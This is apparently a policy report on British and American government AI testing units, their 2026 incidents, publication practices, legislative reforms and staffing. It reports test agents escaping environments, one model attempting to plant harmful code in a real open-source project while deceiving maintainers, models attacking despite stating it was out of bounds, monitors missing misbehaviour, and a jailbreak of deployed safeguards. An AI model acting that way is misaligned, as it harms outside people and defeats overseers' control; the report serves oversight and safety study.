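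AISI found that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and, without being told to, deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people's vigilance.

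| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These shares do not give a rate that applies elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the task appeared impossible without going outside its limits. That probably raised the count, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

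The zeros for the other five models are weak evidence too. If those models shared their 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one-in-eight chance of nine clean runs. The count also can't show how any of these models would behave in ordinary use with the filters on.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged a testing machine that was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code change. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had gone unnoticed since Saturday 25 July. AISI had not built any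 monitoring for the exercise itself, so the activity was only caught by a general alarm.

AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, a week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. Waiting to publish was sensible because an earlier announcement might have led other people to the leftover accounts.

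Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour and sharing the findings was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". This is only partly convincing because, although the finding was valuable, AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and discovered the deception by accident.

### Haste or a shared blind spot

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, introduced the disclosure on his blog with "It happened again." That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be offline.

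So many incidents in one summer suggest that the whole field had missed a risk. AISI called its settings common practice, and Anthropic also described running cyber tests without the usual safeguards as standard. Even security specialists had been worrying mainly about intruders gaining access to models, rather than models reaching other people, as happened in July. In May the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, had raised that concern about intruders, finding no common framework for securing outside testers' access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

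But the incidents had different causes, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating them as the same. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw and harmed Hugging Face. A testing contractor connected Anthropic's agents to the internet by mistake, while AISI opened the internet connection in its own test on purpose.

AISI also had earlier warnings. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, four days before the trouble at AISI began. AISI published its findings on cheating by models the same day, and in March it had released a test of whether agents could break out of their environments. It already used fine-grained network controls in every other kind of evaluation.

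Haste explains only part of the failure. The misconfigured instructions look like the work of a team that had not checked its exercise properly, but the internet access was an old decision. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A slower unit could easily have made the same mistake. Common practice explains why AISI first allowed the access, but not why it left the access open after OpenAI's disclosure.

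A small pilot would probably have exposed the problem. It occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's runs, so ten closely watched runs would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of showing it, or somewhat less if later agents went wrong because of what earlier ones had left behind. An oversight unit can keep this part of early release, starting small and correcting mistakes, provided it works in a closed environment.

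### The October follow-up

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that most of the paused work could resume. With help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

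Later that month, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had acted as it did. The researchers worked entirely offline, using software that simulated a realistic response to each of the model's actions. They restarted the model from just before the attack, and to the summary of earlier work it continued from they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

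With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. In a wider comparison, six of the seven models often showed the same gap between their answers and their actions.

The test conditions alone cannot explain the incident, because models behaved differently under the same conditions. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. A unit still cannot rely on choosing a well-behaved model, since it usually has to test a model to find out how it behaves. AISI concluded that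 test environments must prevent harm whether or not models act as expected.

Offline tests are safer, but they may be a poor guide to what a model would do outside them, which is partly why AISI had allowed internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiments because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

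The UK government cites public understanding and trust as reasons to publish AISI's results, which also go to companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. But AISI withholds companies' secrets, sensitive security material and details that would help attackers. It decides case by case and has published no detailed rule that would let an outsider predict what it will withhold.

When The New York Times visited AISI in spring 2026, the institute's red team got a chatbot to provide a recipe for anthrax, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, so readers learned that its safeguards had failed but not which chatbot attackers could use to get the recipe. AISI does publish some attack research. In February 2026 it described an automated way past the strongest safeguards, presumably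 because developers need to understand a method to defend against it.

Much of the anonymity in the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) protects companies' secrets. Raconteur found that AISI had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. AISI's trends report plots the best score so far, so readers can see the frontier advance but not how weaker models did. AISI has a strong reason to be discreet because it relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But once a model is on sale, its existence is no longer secret, and anonymity mostly protects the company's reputation. AISI has since named models more often, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of the July incident.

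Public examples of withheld intelligence are hard to find. The AI Security Institute lists the NCSC, defence scientists and the national security community among the partners that help it understand existing threats. If a test question drew on what an agency knew about a real plot, publishing the question would reveal that knowledge, and publishing the score alone might reveal some of it.

An independent reviewer can provide some reassurance when the public cannot see the evidence. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full records of the July incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the records with METR, a non-profit tester, for a separate review.

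### Procedures for dangerous tests

A unit has to set up containment before a test starts. On 16 October the US centre and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies and testers, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, using disposable machines where possible, and limiting its connections to a list of approved addresses. A unit can keep a test somewhat realistic by stocking the test network with the tools an attacker would download. It also needs more than one barrier, because set-up errors recur, as one did in AISI's Zero Energy range.

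A person or a program also has to watch the run as it happens. After the summer's incidents the NCSC warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Often one AI model reads another's actions and reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor should therefore check what an agent does as well as how it explains itself. The alarm that worked in July responded to network traffic, not the agent's reasons.

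The unit must also decide in advance who can stop a run. A run may last all night or all weekend, and a tester with only a few days' access to an unreleased model has a reason to let it finish. The person on duty should be able to halt it without asking the research director or the developer, and software should halt it automatically when an agent leaves its permitted area. The American practices also call for a shutdown policy that covers monitor failures. Before a restart, the operator should check that the monitoring, logs and shutdown mechanism work, and senior leaders should agree that the risk is acceptable.

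Incident reporting starts with telling the people affected, who may not know that anything has happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models reached did not notice until someone told them. Under the American practices, operators should share incidents and near misses with the government and tell the public as early as feasible. In Britain, Narayan announced in October that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The details are unsettled, including whether a government tester would have to report its own incidents and near misses.

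A unit can report accurately only if it recorded how it set up each test. SC Media's commentary proposes a "receipt" for every evaluation, so that a tester who discovers a faulty setting months later can tell which runs it affected. AISI had to search its old tests for earlier incidents, and had scanned about 40,000 records when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* described the audit.

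## Getting test results acted on

GDS staff could fix faults in GOV.UK themselves, and GDS could refuse a department money for technology it thought badly planned. AISI and the US centre can do neither. They can tell a company that its model will help people break into networks, but others decide whether to act. Transformer pointed out in July 2026 that no AI company or other part of the American government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. AISI has no regulatory powers either.

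### Five ways a finding can lead to action

Developers probably act on test results more often than anyone else, because weak safeguards embarrass them and they can usually fix the weaknesses. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the centre found. The centre may have reported faults privately, so the lists don't prove that it missed them. Relying on developers works less well when the problem is the model's ability and not its safeguards, because the remedy is then to delay the model or limit who can use it, which costs the company sales.

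Ministers can spend money, negotiate with other governments and propose laws. In October 2026, after the summer's testing incidents, Narayan promised to amend a cyber security bill. AISI had disclosed one of those incidents itself, but those at OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as prominent.

Security agencies can protect government systems without asking a developer's permission. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran hackathons in which frontier AI found over 400 flaws in public sector software, which staff then patched. It is unclear whether a particular AISI result prompted the hackathons. AISI has a clearer link to a project that Narayan announced at the same time, in which it will work with the NCSC and the culture and digital department to find out how to contain AI agents that cause incidents.

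Standards can influence companies whose models a unit never tests. In October, for example, the US centre helped to publish practices for containing agents, though companies are free to ignore them.

Press coverage helped AISI in September, when the Financial Times revealed that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. MPs asked questions, and by mid-October AISI was testing the latest generation of models again. The US centre has largely lost publicity as a source of pressure because in June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models. In August, Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

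### The June 2026 controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that used it to defend their software. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

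Some officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post account carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access, but people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls. Others in the administration urged caution.

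Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan 2026). Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 that afternoon and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

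Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation covers goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Neither ground depends on a test by the centre. The legal footing was also uncertain, because Anthropic's models stay on computers it controls and customers use them remotely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool because governments designed them for goods and information that cross borders.

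The centre had tested the model only days before, apparently with little effect on the outcome. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which includes Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, but nobody from the centre. Chris Fall, then the centre's head, joined technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the letter.

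Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a different account at a House hearing in July. He said the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and was not "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named the centre.

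Kessler may be right that the centre's work mattered indirectly. Officials would have cared less about a bypass if they had not believed the underlying model was very good at hacking, and the centre was one of the bodies that had tested it. But they presumably believed that on 9 June too, when the government let the release go ahead. Amazon's report was new, and the demand followed it.

The centre seems to have disagreed with the ban over whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the centre could no longer publish its own assessment.

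Anthropic's tests also suggest that the bypass gave attackers little. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight older or weaker models, and all of them completed it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, compared the government's response to giving the death penalty for a speeding ticket.

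Some of the officials' worries had nothing to do with safeguards, however. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, alleged that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports, citing one person, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, the officials were concerned about who had the model, which the centre's tests could not have shown.

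The centre had more visible influence on the end of the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The centre's tests gave officials a technical reason to restore access, but Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were already pressing Commerce to do so.

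The controls made other developers more cautious. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). At the July hearing a congressman doubted that the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Voluntary testing in America is therefore backed by a threat, but the power to act on it lies with Kessler's bureau rather than the centre.

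### What AISI's connections have produced

AISI's leaders have included advisers to prime ministers and a GCHQ official, and its staff work closely with the NCSC. Few units of its size can reach the head of government so easily.

These links have brought AISI money and attention. The October Budget increased its funding, and Burnham asked it to publish its November letter to him. British ministers also talked to the Americans that autumn about the models AISI was waiting for, and AISI received some of them.

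There is no public case of the British government stopping, delaying or attaching conditions to a release because of an AISI result. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost access to the model three days after the launch because of a letter from Washington. In the published accounts, AISI had no part in that decision. Its findings have probably changed models mainly through developers, who would have received them even if AISI had no allies in Downing Street.

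AISI's connections are still valuable because a minister who trusts the testers can act quickly once a law gives him the power to do so. For now, British ministers can only ask American developers to listen. The American government showed in June that it could stop a model within a day, but it decided to do so largely without its testers.

The White House has since become more involved with the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to manage it jointly with him, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce for the plan to move three of the centre's officials. The White House's involvement could give the centre the kind of access AISI has, and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could instead soften or suppress findings that the industry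 dislikes. Their fear is reasonable while the centre can't publish its assessments, because outsiders would not know what the White House had changed.

### Ways to give testers more force

The most modest reform would put the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do this, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A hostile administration would find it harder to abolish a body created by Congress, and specialists might be more willing to join one with a secure future. But the centre would do much the same work as now, and companies would still have no duty to act on its test results. The law would also need specific protections for the director's job and for publication to prevent a repeat of 2026, when the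 White House removed Collin Burns and stopped the centre's reports.

The act's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment that would have provided the money, and another that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Writing a unit's current staffing into law can keep it from growing.

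A legal right to test would go much further. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer generally could not release it until it had carried out the agency's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

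A mandatory 60-day review would solve the problem AISI had with Mythos 5.1, which its developer didn't provide for testing. It would also give testers much more time than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. But it would take up half of the roughly four months between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and it would delay defenders' tools along with attackers'. The deadline limits the damage from a slow agency, but an understaffed one would end up approving models by default.

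Compulsion could also make the tests worse. Testers rely on help from the developer's staff as well as a copy of the model. A law can require a company to hand over files, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer their concerns. If the engineers' answers could lead to a ban, the company's lawyers would probably want to read them before the testers did.

The events of June are some evidence against this objection. Once the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It was preparing to go public and had just lost its main product for over two weeks, so it had strong reasons to be agreeable. Its promises show that a company under pressure may offer more cooperation on paper, but not whether its engineers became more candid.

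The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would spread the work by having the centre license private organisations to audit frontier models. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Private firms can pay more than government and hire faster, and Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

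Auditors that developers choose and pay would have a reason not to upset them, much as AISI does when it depends on companies for access. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Licensing auditors might give the centre some influence over their standards, but the centre would then spend part of its time checking auditors instead of models.

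The AI Security and Innovation Act orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Moving it to another department would put it closer to people with power but would not give it new authority. The centre is already in the same department, Commerce, as the bureau that imposed the June controls, yet its testers were not included in the first discussions.

The most ambitious option is a regulator that can block releases. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the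 administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. A regulator with published rules would address both Anthropic's call for a transparent process and Meeks's complaint.

A regulator would need to decide which test results justify action, and there is little science to guide that decision. AISI declines to certify any model as safe. Anthropic argued in June that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, nobody could release anything, and it is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but it would then be relying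 on a standard written by companies it regulates.

Combining testing and enforcement in one body would also make developers treat every tester as a potential prosecutor. A smaller change would leave the centre as an adviser and require the Commerce Secretary to obtain its written assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any disagreement with it. This would have added perhaps a day or two in June, and if the government had overruled its own experts, Congress could have read why.

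### Bills and plans in December 2026

None of these reforms is law.

| Proposal | Effect on testing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (US) | Puts the centre into law, with $20 million a year | Passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Takes the centre out of NIST and has it license auditors | Discussion draft from 4 June, since split into smaller bills |
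| FRONTIER Act (US) | Requires audits, risk plans and incident reports from developers of the largest models | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (US) | Requires NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to committees |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amendments (UK) | Cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | Announced on 12 October; details unsettled |

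In September, Obernolte hoped to combine several of the American bills for a House vote in December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, which most Democrats would not accept, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

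The same dispute affects the FRONTIER Act, which took its safety rules from the draft. The Act applies only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, so it would miss a smaller but dangerous one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

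Britain's plans are vaguer. The government is "examining stronger legal protections", according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), and Narayan's amendments would also ensure that someone can properly review a serious AI incident. Under the measures he announced, AISI would still have no basis in statute and no right to demand a model. A reporting duty could still help AISI if the government passes the reports on, since companies now choose whether to share that information.

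How much the duty helps will depend on its definitions. Neal Swaelens, head of the company Manifold Security, said that the government still had to decide which organisations the duty would cover and what would count as an incident or a frontier system. He also wanted companies to monitor their agents as they run, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. He pointed out that an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in 2026 and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it.

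## Keeping the unit alive when the government changes

Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden both set up AI units in 2023. Sunak lost a general election in July 2024, and Biden left office the following January. No Act of Parliament or Congress protected the units, so the new governments could keep, change or close them largely as they liked. Labour ministers kept AISI and renamed it. The Trump administration took over USDS and lost most of the AI staff hired under Biden within about three months, but the small team that tested companies' models carried on.

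### From USDS to the DOGE Service

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order renaming USDS the United States DOGE Service, which kept the old initials. The order made the head of the service report to the White House chief of staff and created a temporary organisation inside the service to carry out Trump's efficiency drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Elon Musk led the drive for its first four months. Agencies had to set up their own DOGE teams.

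Trump did not need Congress to take over USDS, because Obama had created it without a law. It was also a convenient choice because it was already part of the President's office and had spent ten years sending engineers into other agencies. Musk's team wanted to send people into agencies too, though mostly to cut spending and staff.

At the start of March, GSA closed 18F, which had helped the tax authority build Direct File, a free online tax filing service. Brookings says the upheaval at the two teams halted Direct File, among other projects.

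### Why the recent hires were easy to dismiss

New federal employees normally serve a year's probation, or a two-year trial period in many posts outside the competitive service. During that time, an agency can dismiss them with little explanation, and they have few rights of appeal. Staff on fixed terms can also lose their jobs if the agency declines to renew them.

The AI Talent Surge had used both kinds of appointment. Agencies had made about 172 hires through it by the end of March 2024 and about 250 by the end of October. If both totals count people the same way, at least 78 of the recruits, or 31 per cent, had served less than a year when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. Nobody hired under Biden's order had served more than about sixteen months, so anyone with a two-year trial period was still in it.

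Probation explains only part of the loss. In the federal job listings that Brookings analysed, only about a quarter of the technical adverts specifying AI skills dated from 2024 or later, and most people hired through the older ones should have finished probation by 2025. Brookings notes that the cuts also removed experienced technologists who had spent years persuading agencies to modernise.

In *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Bennett (2025) reported for TIME, citing several former federal officials, that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the 200 or more AI recruits. The DOGE team had dismissed some recruits who were probationary or term staff, and others had lost their jobs when it absorbed USDS or when Musk eliminated 18F.

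The only figure comes from Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year and thought that about 10 per cent, or 25 people, were still in government. This was an estimate, not a count from personnel records, and Quirarte made it from outside government, having resigned 23 days into the new administration. Former Biden officials also had reasons to describe the losses in strong terms, and neither the White House nor OMB answered TIME's questions. But the true share would have to be five times the estimate for even half of the group to remain, so it is probably right that most had left.

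Soon afterwards, on 3 April, a memo from Russell Vought, the head of OMB, told agencies to recruit people who had designed and run AI systems. The departed staff had those skills. They had been using AI to shorten waits at Social Security and to help veterans follow their medical care, the kind of work the memo encouraged. Deirdre Mulligan, who had run the White House's AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government.

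### The DHS AI Corps and the US Tech Force

The DHS AI Corps survived the first round of cuts, but Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security Secretary who launched it, left with Biden. By March 2026 the corps had reportedly disbanded and its members had moved to other jobs in the department. If so, Homeland Security kept some of the team's skills. USDS, by contrast, continued as an organisation, but many of its people left.

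The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, looks much like what the administration had dismantled. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms, four times the size of Biden's AI cohort, and private companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. Federal News Network reported that in 2026 the administration built on the model to recruit more IT workers, which suggests officials were satisfied with the recruiting. It is too early to judge retention or the quality of the work, since people who started in 2026 will not finish their terms until 2028.

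Brookings called this kind of fixed-term hiring helpful but insufficient, noting that career officials who dislike a new tool can wait for the visiting technologists to leave. This criticism also applies to USDS and the Biden recruits. A tour of duty attracts people who would not accept a permanent government job, but a unit staffed only by such people has to be rebuilt every few years, even when no president is trying to get rid of it.

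Permanent posts have also become less secure. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reports that Trump moved around 8,000 federal workers into a category without civil service protections, which makes it much easier for agencies to dismiss them. The category is meant for jobs that influence policy, which could plausibly include leading a team that advises on dangerous AI models.

### The US centre's new name and old work

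The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump's return. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation". His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "pro-innovation, pro-science". He complained at the time that censorship and regulation had hidden "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

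The centre's work changed less than the language used to describe it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected the centre to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and expanded its work with industry in May 2026. Paul Christiano, whom the Biden administration had appointed, was still its head of AI safety that July.

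Trump's AI Action Plan also gave the centre a job that the new administration cared about, which was to study Chinese models, including how far they repeat the Communist Party's talking points. The centre published several assessments of these models in 2025 and 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the general abilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched those of an American model released about six months earlier. Such measurements were clearly useful to a White House that wanted to stay ahead of China.

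### Burns, Fall and the empty post

The centre's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was out within days.

Accounts differ on how Burns lost the job. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said instead that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the joining formalities, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. These versions are fairly close, since a director might well still be filling in forms on his fourth day. In all of them, officials reversed an appointment the department had already made.

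Anthropic had by then refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model anyway, but the government was apparently unwilling to let one of the company's former researchers run a testing centre.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a safer choice politically because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be true, and there is no good evidence that anyone forced Fall out. But a department that plans a temporary appointment usually has a successor nearly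 ready. Commerce expected to name one "in the coming weeks", and Raman was still acting director in early November, more than fifteen weeks later.

The centre had been losing influence even before Fall resigned. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that earlier in July the White House had set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and had named Commerce and Homeland Security as participants but not the centre. By then the centre had spent months testing how well AI models find such vulnerabilities. After Fall left, it had nobody whose main job was to argue for it.

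### What the centre stopped publishing

Officials also restricted what the centre could tell the public. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's latest executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

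That order, signed a week earlier, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and to decide which models were powerful enough for it to cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with AI developers and researchers. The centre's remit is to lead "unclassified" evaluations, so the order moved one of its main subjects into a process it did not control.

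The centre still published some work during the pause. On 17 July it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, and later that month it and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. It continued to issue guidance on testing into November. Officials seem to have been more willing to let the centre publish on Chinese models than on American ones, perhaps more because of politics than secrecy.

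Even the centre's work on Chinese models was reportedly narrowed. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's own plan had called for evaluating both. Khanna (2026) asked for an explanation by 1 September.

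The centre has supporters in both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June to ask that the centre be able to keep publishing where possible. He supported the NSA's new role but thought the two bodies should work together. He and Khanna both stressed what the centre had revealed about Chinese AI. That argument wins support from both parties but does less to protect the centre's work on American companies' models.

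### Reporting to the White House

By November the centre's officials had received the informal request to report to a White House office, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives two views of the request. Supporters think closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. They have a case, since the centre's formal place inside Commerce had not given it a part in Gold Eagle or much say over the controls on Anthropic's models.

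Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

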